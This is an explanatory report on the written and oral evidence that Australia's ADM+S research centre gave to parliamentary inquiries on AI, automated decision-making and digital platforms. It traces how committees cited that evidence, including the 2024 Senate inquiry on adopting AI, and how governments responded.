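# ADM+S evidence to Australian parliamentary inquiries on AI and digital platforms

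## What is ADM+S, and how does its evidence reach a parliamentary committee?

The ARC Centre of Excellence for Automated Decision-Making and Society (ADM+S) is an Australian research centre that studies computer systems that make decisions about people or help officials and companies make them. It is based at RMIT University in Melbourne, and its main funder is the Australian Research Council (ARC), a federal agency that pays for university research. ADM+S researchers regularly give evidence to parliamentary committees on AI, government automation, social media, misinformation and privacy. A committee can cite that evidence without agreeing with it, and the government can ignore the committee even when it does agree.

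### The centre and its people

ADM+S began a seven-year programme in mid-2020. Sources differ on when its funding ends. In a media release, ADM+S (2024) gave the funding period as 2020 to 2027. *ARC Automated Decision Making + Society*, a page from member university UNSW, gives the same end date, but the ADM+S home page gives 2020 to 2026. Seven years from mid-2020 runs into 2027, so the later date is very probably right.

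Eight universities belong to the centre: RMIT, Melbourne, Monash, Swinburne, Sydney, UNSW, Queensland and the Queensland University of Technology (QUT). Older descriptions count nine because they include Western Sydney University, a former member that still appears in RMIT's *ARC Centre of Excellence for Automated Decision-Making and Society*. The centre's *Annual Report 2025* lists 230 members and 20 partner organisations. The partners include the Australian Council of Social Service, the German watchdog AlgorithmWatch, Google Australia and the telecommunications company Telstra. These partnerships are relevant when reading the centre's evidence on digital platforms, but they do not prove bias.

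The centre's staff come from eleven disciplines, including law, regulatory theory, computer science, data science, sociology and anthropology, so a contract lawyer, a machine-learning researcher and a media scholar may write a submission together. A team called the Regulatory Project, which ADM+S describes as its hub for dealing with government, handles much of the policy work.

Kimberlee Weatherall, a law professor at the University of Sydney, is the most prominent member of that team. The other senior lawyers are Christine Parker and Jake Goldenfein at Melbourne, and José-Miguel Bello y Villarino (Sydney), Henry Fraser (QUT) and Lina Przhedetsky (Melbourne) are frequent co-authors. Paul Henman at Queensland and Terry Carney, an emeritus professor at Sydney, are the regular contributors on welfare and government automation. The director of ADM+S is Julian Thomas, a media and communications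 scholar at RMIT, who held the post as of 4 November 2026 according to ADM+S's *Automation and the future of human and planetary health* (2026). Jean Burgess of QUT is associate director.

### Automated decisions, AI and Robodebt

Automated decision-making (ADM) means using a computer system to make a decision or help a person make one. The term refers to what a system is used for, whereas "artificial intelligence" (AI) refers to how it works, usually by learning patterns from data. Software that learns from past hiring to score job applicants is both ADM and AI. A phone app that recognises birds is AI, but it doesn't make decisions about anyone. Ordinary code that stops a payment when a form is late is ADM without AI.

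This matters when drafting a law, because a statute that covers only AI will miss automated systems that are just a few lines of code. Bello y Villarino, Carney, Weatherall and four co-authors made a similar point to the Attorney-General's Department in February 2025. According to ADM+S's summary, *Call for a more comprehensive regulatory framework for automated decision-making* (2025), they thought the department's consultation paper focused too much on AI-based systems, and wanted standards for every technical system that government uses.

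*Pintarich* (2018) concerned a computer-generated letter in which the Tax Office offered a man terms for settling his debt. A majority of the Full Federal Court held that the letter was not a legal decision because no officer had gone through the mental process of reaching one. Justice Duncan Kerr dissented. In 2025 Goldenfein worked with Kerr on a meeting of scholars and public servants about the case's implications for automated government.

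Robodebt made all this a political matter. It was an automated scheme that the Australian Government ran from 2015 to 2019 to recover welfare debts. The scheme compared people's yearly income, from tax records, with the fortnightly income they had declared while on benefits. If the figures did not match and the person could not supply payslips, the system averaged the yearly income across the fortnights and assumed the person had earned that amount in each one.

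Suppose someone earned A$26,000 between July and December, lost the job, and claimed benefits from January to June with no income. Averaging turns that into A$1,000 for each of the year's 26 fortnights. The person then appears to have under-reported A$1,000 a fortnight for six months and to owe money back. But entitlement depended on income in each fortnight, so the debt had no basis in law, as the government conceded in the Federal Court in November 2019.

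This calculation is division, not AI, but it was done at a scale that no human staff could have managed, and it left welfare recipients to disprove the result. A royal commission under Catherine Holmes reported in July 2023 and recommended, among many other things, a consistent legal framework for automation in government services and a body to monitor it. The centre had sent the commission a submission, listed on the commission's website as ADM+S (2023) and dated 1 March. This was not evidence to Parliament, because the executive government sets up royal commissions. iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* covers a federal move to regulate ADM, led by the Attorney-General.

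### From terms of reference to government response

A parliamentary inquiry begins with terms of reference, the written questions that a house of Parliament, or sometimes a minister, refers to a committee. The committee then calls for submissions, which anyone may send. It decides whether to accept and publish each submission, and normally gives it a number. From then on, parliamentary privilege protects the author from lawsuits over its contents.

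The committee then holds hearings. It chooses its witnesses mostly from people who have made written submissions, and many submitters are never invited. Members from several parties ask questions, and Hansard staff transcribe the answers. A hearing is useful to a researcher largely because the questions show what the members doubt and what they have not understood.

Committee staff then draft a report for the chair, and the members amend it and adopt it by majority. The Senate Environment and Communications Legislation Committee's *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026) is a recent example, reporting on a bill that makes online services responsible for their users' safety. It first describes the bill's purpose and main provisions, then sets out the support, objections and suggested changes on each issue, alongside the department's replies. Members who disagree with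 the majority can attach a dissenting report, and those who agree only in part often attach "additional comments".

The last step is the government response, a formal reply to each recommendation. The government may accept a recommendation, accept it "in principle", reject it, or just "note" it, which commits ministers to nothing. The Senate expects a reply within three months but often does not get one. According to the dates in Jay's *A Response To The Australian Government's Response To The Senate AI Report*, the Senate's select committee on adopting AI reported in November 2024 and the government responded in April 2026, about 17 months later.

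Inquiries into bills move much faster, because Parliament is waiting to vote. The government introduced the Digital Duty of Care Bill on 15 October 2026, the committee reported in November, and Parliament had passed the bill by 25 November, the date of Jacqueline So's news report *Parliament passes Digital Duty of Care legislation* (2026). That left only a few weeks to seek changes to the bill through the committee.

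Committees also differ in how long they last and who chairs them. A select committee is set up for one inquiry and dissolves once it has reported, while a standing committee covers a subject area for the whole term of a parliament. Most Senate standing committees come in pairs. The legislation committee examines bills and has a government chair, and the references committee examines broader questions and has a non-government chair. Joint committees draw members from both houses and can be select or standing. The 2024 joint committee on social media was a select committee, while the Joint Committee of Public Accounts and Audit is permanent and has its own Act. State committees report to state parliaments, and only the state government has to respond to them.

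A committee's endorsement matters more when the government controls the committee. Labor, the governing party, held three of the six seats on the Digital Duty of Care committee and the chair, which carries a casting vote. Support from such a committee is a fair sign that ministers find an idea acceptable. A select committee with an opposition or crossbench majority can recommend almost anything, and the government loses little by rejecting its recommendations.

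### What a citation shows

A citation shows that committee staff read a submission and found a use for it. Its place in the report usually shows whether the committee agreed, because reports tend to separate evidence from the committee's own view. Parliament of Australia's *Complementary and alternate approaches to online safety*, a chapter on children's safety online, first presents the participants' evidence and then the committee's view and recommendations. A footnote in the first part records that somebody made an argument, while any agreement from the committee appears in the second.

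The centre's own records do not always make this distinction. ADM+S's highlights of early 2025 include being cited in the public accounts committee's report on AI in the public sector, on matters including "areas of stakeholder concern" and the current regulatory framework. A citation under stakeholder concern shows only that the committee recorded the concern. A Monash University catalogue entry for the ADM+S submission on social media credits a citation to "the Federal Government's" joint select committee. The committee belonged to Parliament, and its citation did not commit the government to anything. ADM+S also has a reason to count citations generously, because its strategic objectives include measuring its impact through the use of its research in policy papers and submissions.

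A missing citation is also weak evidence that a submission had no effect, because a committee may adopt a recommendation that dozens of organisations made and cite only two of them in its footnotes.

The evidence a committee cites may come from an individual affiliate rather than from the centre. A House of Representatives committee quoted Emmanuelle Walkowiak, an ADM+S affiliate, in its report on the digital transformation of workplaces. ADM+S also lists this as a highlight, but describes the submission as Walkowiak's.

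### Evidence to departments, and the August 2023 paper

Most of what ADM+S writes for government does not go to a parliamentary committee. Of the eleven submissions it lists for 2025, two did. The others went to federal and state departments, the Productivity Commission, the Queensland Audit Office and similar bodies. A department consults because a minister is considering a policy. It holds no hearings on the record, publishes no dissents and need not explain what it did with the advice, but its officials write the policy. The same subject can go to both a department and a committee. ADM+S's *Digital duty of care for online safety and platform accountability in Australia* (2026), published that June, responded to a government issues paper on the duty of care four months before there was a bill for the Senate committee to examine.

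The centre's most important departmental submission for its later evidence on AI went to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources on 4 August 2023. It responded to the department's discussion paper, *Safe and responsible AI in Australia*. Weatherall led the submission and coordinated the contributions, according to Campbell (2023) in *ADM+S Submission to the Commonwealth Government's Discussion Paper*. The submission covers 19 consultation questions, identifies gaps in how Australia enforces existing law against AI, and compares voluntary schemes with stricter ones. The 27 other contributors, listed as Bednarz, Bello y Villarino and colleagues in *ADM+S submission to the Safe and responsible AI in Australia discussion paper*, wanted to go beyond the familiar harms of bias and lost privacy. They pointed out that generative AI is a general-purpose technology within complex supply chains.

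Supply chains matter because they can complicate liability. One company trains a model, another builds a product on it, and a bank or hospital uses the product. If a customer is harmed, it may be very hard to establish which of them was at fault, or even why the system did what it did. Centre researchers returned to this problem in a later ADM+S commentary, *Australia's official plan for AI safety*, and complained that the limits they had identified in 2023 still had no systematic fix.

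If suing afterwards works badly, the obvious alternative is ex ante regulation, which imposes duties before harm occurs. Its risk-based form makes developers and users of AI assess and reduce risks, with stricter duties for riskier uses. A tool that ranks welfare claims would carry heavy obligations, and a spam filter almost none. The usual objection is that regulators must guess which uses are dangerous before there is much evidence, and that firms pay when those guesses are wrong.

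In the Australian Government's *Safe and Responsible AI in Australia Consultation, Interim Response*, ministers said they wanted AI in high-risk settings to be safe while low-risk uses carried on "largely unimpeded". In September 2024, the government's *Proposals paper for introducing mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings* proposed ten guardrails. These were binding duties for organisations that develop or deploy high-risk AI, including risk management, testing, human oversight, record-keeping and a way for affected people to challenge an outcome. Thirteen ADM+S contributors told the department in reply that the guardrails were not a complete answer but were an important step that Australia could take at once. Their position is recorded in APO's *ARC Centre of Excellence for Automated Decision-Making and Society*, the centre's page in an online policy library. According to ADM+S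 researchers, the government later dropped the guardrails in favour of a National AI Plan that relies on existing law. The guardrails are distinct from the safeguards for frontier AI companies, which develop the most advanced models. The prime minister announced those safeguards on 10 November 2026, according to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026).

### Inquiries with ADM+S evidence

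ADM+S has documented submissions to five parliamentary inquiries besides the 2024 Senate inquiry on adopting AI. The details come from the social media submission, ADM+S (2024), the centre's annual report and the APO library. Several submissions don't identify a lead author, so the table gives the first author listed. "Unconfirmed" means that someone may or may not have testified.

| Inquiry | Date of submission | Lead or first-named author | Testimony |
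| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Joint Select Committee on Social Media and Australian Society | 28 June 2024 | James Meese (lead) | Unconfirmed |
| Joint Committee of Public Accounts and Audit, on public sector use of AI | Before the committee's report of early 2025 | Not given | Unconfirmed |
| Senate Select Committee on Information Integrity on Climate Change and Energy | 2025 | Mark Andrejevic (alphabetical list of 15) | Unconfirmed |
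| Senate Environment and Communications committees, on the search engine safety code and the under-16 social media ban | 2025 | Axel Bruns (first of seven) | Unconfirmed |
| New South Wales Legislative Council Public Accountability and Works Committee, on data centres | Not given | Lina Przhedetsky (first of six) | Unconfirmed |

The Digital Duty of Care inquiry may belong here too. According to a headline of 12 November 2026 on the ADM+S website, researchers contributed evidence to it, but it is unclear from the headline whether that evidence was written or oral.

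## What did ADM+S tell the 2024 Senate inquiry on adopting AI, and what use was made of it?

The Senate inquiry on adopting AI is the best case for tracing the centre's evidence from start to finish, because the submission, the committee's report, a dissent and the government's response are all public. The Senate set up the select committee on 26 March 2024. The committee received 245 public submissions and held six hearings between May and September, according to its final report, the Australian Senate's *Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024).

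Labor's Tony Sheldon chaired the six-member committee, which had two Labor senators, two Coalition senators, a Green and an independent. (The printed member list wrongly gives Linda Reynolds, a Coalition senator, as Labor.) Labor needed crossbench support for a majority report, so the report is a weak guide to ministers' views.

### Submission 146

Weatherall, Angus and colleagues sent the *ADM+S Submission to the Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence* (2024) to the committee on 17 May 2024. Weatherall led the work and 15 others contributed, though they warned that not every contributor endorsed every comment or recommendation. The committee numbered the submission 146. It has no list of recommendations. Its proposals are scattered through the text, and some are much firmer than others. The authors say flatly that Australia should invest in safety research, but on liability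 they mostly ask questions.

While ADM+S was writing its submission, OpenAI released GPT-4o, a model that handles text, sound, images and video. ADM+S thought it matched or beat the other leading models, and that AI was turning from a research field into a consumer product that Australians would encounter whether they chose to or not. It also wrote that AI agents could now communicate and work with each other. ADM+S made these judgements in May 2024, basing some of them on company demonstrations that were only days old, and the technology has changed a lot since. The legal argument depends much less on these judgements.

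That argument starts from the fact that a lawsuit usually deals with one person's loss after it has happened, whereas an AI system can harm many people quickly. Weatherall and colleagues therefore wanted to supplement existing remedies with risk-based duties that apply before harm occurs, including a duty to keep monitoring a system once it was in use. They described an emerging international consensus for this approach, but part of their evidence was a US executive order of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

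On liability, they asked whether the law should widen its concept of a "manufacturer", and whether product liability should cover software updates that cause defects. They also thought that consumer guarantees probably bind a company that sells an AI app but not the company that built the underlying model. For example, if a tutoring app gave a student dangerous advice, the student's family might have a claim against the app's seller but not the model's developer. They also asked whether, when nobody can trace the technical error, a court could instead look for fault in decisions about documentation, risk management or marketing.

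The submission raised collective enforcement, through class actions or a right for representative groups to sue, as a way to address widespread, low-level harm. If a system overcharges a million customers by A$20 each, for example, they lose A$20 million in total, but no single customer has much reason to go to court.

ADM+S treated government use of AI as high-risk, especially where it determines who can get a service. It pointed to US rules that required federal agencies to list their AI systems and stop using any that did not comply. It asked for funding for technical research on AI safety and for "socio-technical" research, which studies the people and organisations around a system. It also wanted researchers to evaluate whether safety measures work, Australia to join the testing partnership that Britain and the United States had just announced, and independent researchers to have better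 access to platform data.

They also wanted Australia to build its own AI instead of relying on imports, and complained that investment was far lower than in comparable countries. Anton van den Hengel, chief scientist of the Australian Institute for Machine Learning, made much the same complaint when he testified in July. According to the University of Adelaide's *AI is the technology of our time* (2024), he told senators that Canada, Singapore and South Korea had spent billions or put in another billion while Australia lagged.

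The most unusual proposal was to treat environmental harm as a matter of AI safety. Risk assessments would then have to cover a system's energy and water use, the mining behind its hardware, and the waste when that hardware is replaced. The submission quoted estimates that the information and communications sector's share of global carbon emissions could rise from 1.4% to 14% or more by 2040, and that 26 queries to GPT-3, already an old model, evaporated about half a litre of water in Australia. The EU's AI Act, which includes environmental protection among its goals, offered a precedent. ADM+S also wanted standards for logging environmental impact, so that companies using AI could account for it in their own carbon reporting.

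### Why an error-free system may not be safe

Most work on AI bias had gone into technical fixes, such as toolkits for "de-biasing" a model. Weatherall and colleagues thought that regulators who concentrated on preventing errors would miss much of the harm. They borrowed a principle from aviation, where engineers recognise that "an error-free system is not necessarily a safe system". Accidents also come from how people communicate, how an organisation divides work, and what operators believe the equipment can do. For AI, a regulator would need to look at how an organisation decides where to use a tool, and at its internal checks.

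A test of Robodebt's arithmetic, for example, would have found nothing wrong, because the harm came from officials' decision to treat an average as evidence of a debt.

This is hard to write into law. A regulator can measure a model's error rate, but it is much harder to specify what makes a decision to deploy the model sound, and the authors say little about how to do so.

### Canada's directive and the EU's Act

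Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making sets out steps that government must follow when it automates decisions. It applies whether or not the system uses AI, so it would cover simple code like Robodebt's. Weatherall and colleagues liked its clarity and called it an appealing blueprint for "a first step" toward AI regulation in Australia. But they had reservations because the directive regulates process and has few provisions that directly forbid harmful uses or results, so a department might complete every step and still put a bad system into service.

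The EU's AI Act goes further, banning some uses outright, including overbroad social scoring and untargeted scraping of biometric data. Before anyone uses a high-risk system, its operator must also reduce the risks to an "acceptable" level. The authors thought the Act's main fault was its very complex structure and drafting.

They also had doubts about the EU leaving some of the details to standards bodies, the organisations that write technical specifications for industry. Such a body may be well placed to decide how to test or document a model. But deciding when the risks of a policing system are acceptable, or what explanation an insurer owes a person after an automated decision, involves rights and the public interest. The authors doubted that standards bodies had the legitimacy or expertise to make those decisions, but didn't say who should make them instead.

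### How the committee cited the centre

Julian Thomas, the centre's director, gave evidence in Canberra on 16 July 2024. Chapter 5 of the final report, Parliament of Australia's *Automated decision-making*, refers to his evidence only once, in a footnote. The footnote is attached to a passage about Alysia Blackham, an associate professor who had pointed to anti-discrimination law as a possible model for regulating AI. It cites her testimony, then adds "See also" and a page of Thomas's. The committee neither quoted nor paraphrased him there, so the footnote shows only that staff thought his evidence was relevant to the same point. Chapter 5 cites no other witness for the centre.

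The committee made more use of the written submission. The table uses the paragraph numbers in the web version, which start at 1.1 instead of 5.1 as in print. The committee's page references to the submission are all one lower than the page numbers printed on it.

| Paragraph | What the submission said | What the committee made of it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.8 | Every New South Wales government portfolio uses ADM; use of generative AI was limited as of 2023 | Accurate on New South Wales, but adds that the findings probably apply to all Australian governments |
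| 1.10 | Models tend to perpetuate biases in their training data | Accurate quotation |
| 1.19 | Controlling bias in a model's output has not yet proven effective | Accurate quotation, without the argument about systems that follows it |
| 1.57 | Should product liability be wider? | The centre "suggested" that it may need to be |
| 1.88 | Canada's directive regulates process and covers all automation | Accurate quotation |
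| 1.89 | The directive is an appealing blueprint for a first step | The directive is an appealing blueprint |
| 1.93 | AI standards raise difficult questions of human rights | Accurate quotation |
| 1.94 | Standards bodies may lack legitimacy and expertise | Standards may be "less effective" at preventing harm |

The committee's change at paragraph 1.57 is mild, because it kept the word "may". The paragraph's placement matters more, because it comes under the heading "Developer liability", after a statement that some participants wanted developers or vendors to bear the liability. The centre had not taken that position, and one of its questions was about fault in how organisations deploy AI.

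The centre's objection was mainly about who has the right to decide what risk the public should bear. At 1.94 the committee changed this into a doubt about whether standards work, which a standards body could answer by writing better standards.

Neither Chapter 1 nor the surveys of AI risks and Australian policy in Chapter 2 cite the centre. Another chapter may well cite it as "ADM+S", because the report's list of abbreviations includes both "ADM+S" and "ARC Centre", and Chapter 5 uses only "ARC Centre". The committee's interim report of October 2024 dealt with AI in elections, on which the submission had offered little beyond a general warning about disinformation.

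All eight of the paragraphs in the table come before the part of the chapter headed "Committee view", which does not name the centre.

### The disagreement over bias

The committee used the centre's evidence to counter van den Hengel, who testified on the same day as Thomas. He argued that a machine's bias is easier to deal with than a person's, because "you can ask a machine how biased it is" and get a true answer. Monash University similarly submitted that patterns of bias in AI are easier to identify and quicker to remedy. After a "However", the committee quoted the centre's view that even the largest technology companies struggle to deal with bias credibly.

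The two sides were partly talking about different problems, detecting bias and removing it. Van den Hengel has a point about detection. An auditor can give a hiring model thousands of pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's sex and count how often the result changes, which nobody can do with a human manager. Asking the model about its own bias is a much worse test. But finding a bias does not remove it. The submission gave the example of Google's Gemini image generator, where an attempt to control bias in its output had recently gone embarrassingly wrong.

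The committee did not directly resolve the disagreement, but its stated view that ADM systems generally operate as "black boxes" is hard to reconcile with van den Hengel's claim that AI decisions are transparent. That view is also too sweeping, because the committee acknowledged in the same chapter that ADM includes ordinary rule-based calculation, which anyone with access to the code can check.

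### What the committee recommended

The committee tabled its final report on 27 November 2024, according to Cyber Daily's *Select committee on adopting AI makes 13 key recommendations* (2024). In September, the government had published a paper on mandatory guardrails that set out three ways to make them law: adapting existing regulatory schemes one by one, passing a framework law with amendments to existing legislation, or creating a new AI Act for the whole economy. The committee chose the AI Act in Recommendation 1. In Recommendations 2 and 3, it asked for a definition of high-risk AI that combined general principles with a list of examples, including large language models.

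This was close to the centre's position, though the centre had not asked for a single AI Act. It had made its submission four months before the three options appeared, and had argued for duties that apply before harm occurs without settling which kind of statute should contain them.

Recommendation 11 concerned a right for people to request meaningful information about how an organisation made a substantially automated decision that had a legal or similarly significant effect on them. Recommendation 12 asked for the legal framework and monitoring body that the Robodebt royal commission had proposed. Weatherall and colleagues had complained in an endnote about slow progress on rights to reasons for automated decisions and information about them. But Recommendation 11 came from the Privacy Act review, and the government had agreed to both proposals before the inquiry began, so the committee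 was pressing ministers to keep existing commitments.

Recommendation 4, on supporting domestic AI capability, and Recommendation 13, on sustainable growth in AI infrastructure, also overlapped somewhat with ADM+S's evidence. None of the 13 recommendations addressed product liability, collective enforcement, funding for safety research or treating environmental harm as a safety matter.

In their *Dissenting report*, the two Coalition members, McGrath and Reynolds, said they would accept an AI Act only as a last resort, to fill gaps that amendments to existing law could not. They worried about lost productivity, and cited financial and digital industry groups that preferred to rely on current regulation. They reserved their position on Recommendation 11 until the Attorney-General's Department had finished consulting. But they called the government's inaction on AI "a disgrace", and quoted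 its January 2024 admission that existing laws did not adequately prevent AI harms before they occurred, which the centre could also have cited in support of an AI Act.

### The government's response and the end of the guardrails

The Australian Government (2026) tabled its response in the House of Representatives on 1 April 2026. It grouped the recommendations under seven themes and described current policy on each. It did not accept or reject them individually, so readers have to infer what ministers decided.

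The government decided against the committee on Recommendations 1 to 3. Its response says that "established laws remain the foundation" for dealing with AI risks, and lists privacy, consumer, workplace and anti-discrimination law among them. It does not propose an AI Act or mention the mandatory guardrails, which the National AI Plan of 2 December 2025 had already replaced with reliance on existing law.

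The case for using existing law is reasonable, because some of it already applies before harm occurs and a new Act could duplicate those rules. The medicines regulator, for example, already oversees AI in medical devices. The first option in the September 2024 paper also relied on existing law and would have written the guardrails into existing schemes, but the response does not adopt that option either. It also does not explain why laws that the government had found inadequate in January 2024 were now an adequate foundation.

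The government's response was closer to ADM+S's position on research. It committed A$29.8 million over four years to an Australian AI Safety Institute, which will test frontier models and work with similar bodies overseas. The institute "will not be a regulator", so it can advise ministers about a dangerous system but cannot order a company to withdraw it.

On automated decisions, the government repeated that it had accepted the royal commission's recommendations and said it was still developing the framework. The framework will cover systems with and without AI, the feature the centre had praised in Canada's directive. The response gives no date for legislation and does not describe the monitoring body.

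The committee recorded in 2024 that the Australian Government had agreed to a right to an explanation. By April 2026 the government was only "considering this proposal" as part of its work on government services, although the original proposal was not confined to government.

From 10 December 2026, a weaker duty will require organisations under the Privacy Act to state in their privacy policies what kinds of decisions they substantially automate and what personal information they use. Rejected applicants would have to read the policy to learn this, and it won't tell them why the system rejected them. The Senate report cites a study that estimated an Australian would need 46 hours a month to read every privacy policy they encounter.

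## What has ADM+S told other inquiries about AI, especially AI in government?

The Senate inquiry covered AI across the economy. ADM+S had more first-hand evidence about AI in government, and gave most of it to two other committees, one in New South Wales and one in the federal Parliament.

### Submission 46 in New South Wales

A committee of the Legislative Council, the state's upper house, ran the New South Wales inquiry. Bello y Villarino and Weatherall (2023) set out the centre's views in Submission 46, *Artificial intelligence (AI) in New South Wales*, on 27 October 2023.

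The state already made agencies assess the risks of some AI projects under its AI Assurance Framework, and an expert AI Review Committee carried out further checks. Bello y Villarino and Weatherall praised the state for making the framework compulsory, but thought the framework had serious gaps.

One was in the law, which usually gives a decision to a minister or an official. The authors could not find any New South Wales statute that properly delegated a decision to an automated process. Another was in the state's oversight, which missed the "upstream" tools that score or sort cases before an official decides anything. For example, if software ranks families for child-protection visits, an official still makes every formal decision but may never see the case of a family near the bottom of the list.

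They also asked what would happen to an agency that assessed a risk badly, or went ahead despite it. Without a consequence, which they called an "or what", an assessment made before launch could not guarantee better systems. It was also unclear who had the final word on whether a system was low or high risk. The developer or the agency usually knows the system best, but both have a reason to rate its risk as low.

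The framework's three risk categories could also give odd results. Losing a welfare payment counts as reversible because the agency can restore the money, but by then the person may have missed the rent and become homeless.

For all of this, the authors wanted clearer legislation, whole-system oversight that did not depend on the AI Review Committee, and public registers of the AI and ADM that government uses. They admitted a register would be hard to build.

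A state can do less about private companies. The authors gave the example of a bank that uses AI to assess mortgage applicants. The branch may be the only party in the supply chain that is in New South Wales, so a state rule aimed at it would miss most of the people who designed the system. The authors also pointed out that New South Wales, unlike some other states, has no human rights act, so some harms from AI might have no legal remedy there.

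The submission also reported that 23.6% of Australians were digitally excluded, meaning they could not readily get, afford or use digital technology, and that the problem was worse in rural and remote areas. On the environment, it suggested reviewing the laws on where companies may put data centres and undersea cables.

### The study with the NSW Ombudsman

In 2023 the centre worked with the NSW Ombudsman, an independent official who investigates complaints about government, to find out which automated systems state agencies and councils were using. Weatherall, Bello y Villarino and colleagues (2024) summarised the work for a federal committee in *Joint Parliamentary Committee of Public Accounts and Audit Inquiry into Public Sector AI Use*. The researchers surveyed public servants, searched the published material of every department, agency and council, and interviewed officials for a few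 case studies.

| Survey result | State departments and agencies | Local councils |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bodies that answered | 77 | 35 |
| Share using or planning to use ADM | 60% | 40% |
| Systems reported | 136 | 77 |

The counts include pilots and plans, which made up about a third of the systems reported. The most common type was the structured decision-making tool, which guides an official's decision without making it. Simple rule-based automation was also common.

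The total of 213 is probably too low, because answering was voluntary and nearly three-quarters of the 128 councils in New South Wales did not reply. The share of councils using ADM could be too high or too low, since a council with no systems may not have bothered to reply.

The study's most useful finding may be how hard it was to find out what agencies had automated. Even with support from senior levels of government, the researchers had great difficulty finding anyone in an agency who could say. They couldn't determine whether agencies had given anyone the job of keeping track. Agency websites were inconsistent about what they disclosed and where.

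In a report to Parliament, the Ombudsman doubted that voluntary reporting would ever be enough and noted that many of the systems fell outside the AI Assurance Framework. People who do not know that software assessed their case are unlikely to ask whether it did so correctly. According to the University of Sydney's *Ground breaking research informs NSW AI inquiry* (2024), the Ombudsman, Paul Miller, said that people need visibility of these systems to exercise any right to have a decision reviewed.

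### The hearing of 8 March 2024

Weatherall and Bello y Villarino testified at the inquiry's first hearing (Nickels, *ADM+S research informs NSW Artificial Intelligence Inquiry*, 2024). The study reached Parliament the same day, and they handed out copies. Weatherall said that public servants had repeatedly asked for more guidance on when and how to automate (transcript, NSW Parliament, *Report on Proceedings Before Portfolio Committee No. 1*, 2024).

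Weatherall also told the members that the researchers had found automation in councils, "rural and metropolitan". The survey alone does not support the claim about rural councils, because none of them reported a concrete system, but she may have been relying on the search of websites and procurement records.

Both witnesses named Canada when asked which country was doing well. Federal agencies there rate the risk of an automated system when they buy it, and a higher rating brings more obligations. Bello y Villarino said that hundreds of systems had been through the process in three years, and that Canada had already amended its rules to cover generative AI. He wanted New South Wales to build something similar on its existing framework. The centre was less enthusiastic two months later, when it told the Senate that Canada's directive regulates process and forbids little.

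The two witnesses differed somewhat on transparency. Bello y Villarino called himself "countercultural" and compared an automated system to a sniffer dog at customs. He said travellers care whether the dog is reliable and have no use for knowing why it barked. He also said that demanding transparency in general could just add paperwork.

The comparison works less well for a debt notice, where the person has to find the mistake, than for a bag search, which settles the matter in minutes. In her answer on appeals, Weatherall said that people may not need the algorithm, but they do need to know which data the agency used so that they can check it. Robodebt's notices had not told them this. Both witnesses supported a form of general disclosure in which agencies would add a few lines about their automated systems to the annual reports they already file.

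Stephen Lawrence, a member of the committee, asked whether the law should stop computers from imposing penalties automatically. Bello y Villarino preferred a very high threshold to a ban. The developer would have to prove that the system made fewer mistakes than the best human decision-maker, not just the average one. Weatherall doubted that a law could cleanly separate punitive decisions from others. If an agency automates only its approvals of a benefit, everyone else has to wait for a human decision, and unless that is just as quick, they have in effect been refused automatically.

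On facial recognition, Weatherall had no information from the police to share, but said that a law on biometric data was well overdue.

### What New South Wales did

The committee reported in July 2024. It made 12 recommendations, including a state AI office, a chief AI officer and AI officers within agencies, according to InnovationAus' *NSW government sets up centralised AI office*. That October the government agreed in principle to investigate setting up an office, and it set one up in 2025. The office will run for an initial two years, coordinating the rollout of AI, writing policy and applying the state's assessment framework, according to iTnews' *NSW government unveils new Office for AI*.

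Submission 46 had asked for independent scrutiny and consequences for bad assessments. It had not asked for an AI office, and one that is also meant to help agencies adopt AI is poorly placed to provide either.

The NSW Government did strengthen the AI Review Committee, which now has its first independent chair, the former human rights commissioner Edward Santow. The new members the government has named include an assistant police commissioner. These changes may well improve the reviews, but oversight still rests with the kind of expert group that Bello y Villarino and Weatherall thought could not provide it alone.

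### The federal public accounts committee

The Joint Committee of Public Accounts and Audit oversees how the federal government spends money and runs its programmes. Weatherall and eight co-authors, with Weatherall as lead, wrote the centre's 25 October 2024 submission to the committee's AI inquiry. They addressed six of the terms of reference and discussed agencies' internal risk controls and the wider legal framework.

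Weatherall and colleagues began by asking the committee to look at all automation, including systems without AI. Their example was the profiling of jobseekers, for which the government had long used a statistical formula to estimate who was likely to stay unemployed. They understood that the formula's replacement used machine learning. Jobseekers could not see how either one worked, and both had the same effect on the help they received.

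#### What agencies used AI for

The committee's first term of reference asked about current and future uses of AI. Some were mundane, such as the speech recognition that Services Australia, the welfare agency, had used to route telephone calls for more than five years. Other agencies used AI to pick out cases for an official to review, and humans still seemed to make nearly all final decisions.

ADM+S warned that this could change without anyone outside an agency noticing. For example, cameras that detect drivers using a phone usually send the image to a person for checking. The agency could drop that check without buying a new system, and even its own senior staff might not know.

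The evidence was weakest on federal agencies. The Digital Transformation Agency, which advises the federal government on technology, had surveyed their use of ADM in 2023 but had not published the results. The authors therefore relied on the New South Wales study, foreign surveys, and the centre's 2021–22 review of Australian social services. That review identified 29 systems from public information. In 19 of them, people claiming help had to enter and monitor the data themselves. The authors expected the federal pattern to differ from the state one, but did not claim to have measured it.

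#### Why existing law was not enough

A tenant in New South Wales asked the state housing department how it calculated rental subsidies. The tenant also requested the source code of the calculator, which a company called Northgate had supplied and ran on its own servers. Because the department formally made each decision, the law did not treat the work as contracted out. If it had, the department would have needed a contract giving it an immediate right to the relevant information. The authors used the case, *O'Brien* (2022), to argue for a right to an explanation that would not depend on access to a company's code.

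Administrative law had a related limit. Courts mostly review individual, final decisions, while the software is often used earlier in the process. Years after the end of Robodebt, agencies were still sending out debt notices without explaining the debts. The authors gave the recent notices for old tax debts as an example.

#### The 2024 policy on AI in government

The submission was most critical of the Digital Transformation Agency's *Policy for the responsible use of AI in government*. The policy was binding, except on defence and intelligence bodies, but its two main requirements were only that agencies appoint officials accountable for AI and publish a statement about their approach to it. It "strongly recommended" training staff. It told agencies to consider finding out where they used AI and keeping an internal register, so an agency could comply without knowing what AI it used. The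 accountable officials had to report new high-risk uses to the Digital Transformation Agency, but not existing ones. The standard for the public statements didn't cover automation without AI.

Canada made structured risk assessment mandatory, and New South Wales also had stronger rules. The United States required federal agencies to contribute to an inventory, which listed 710 uses of AI at the time. According to the authors, even the voluntary standards Australia had drafted for private companies were stronger, although the government had promised to set an example.

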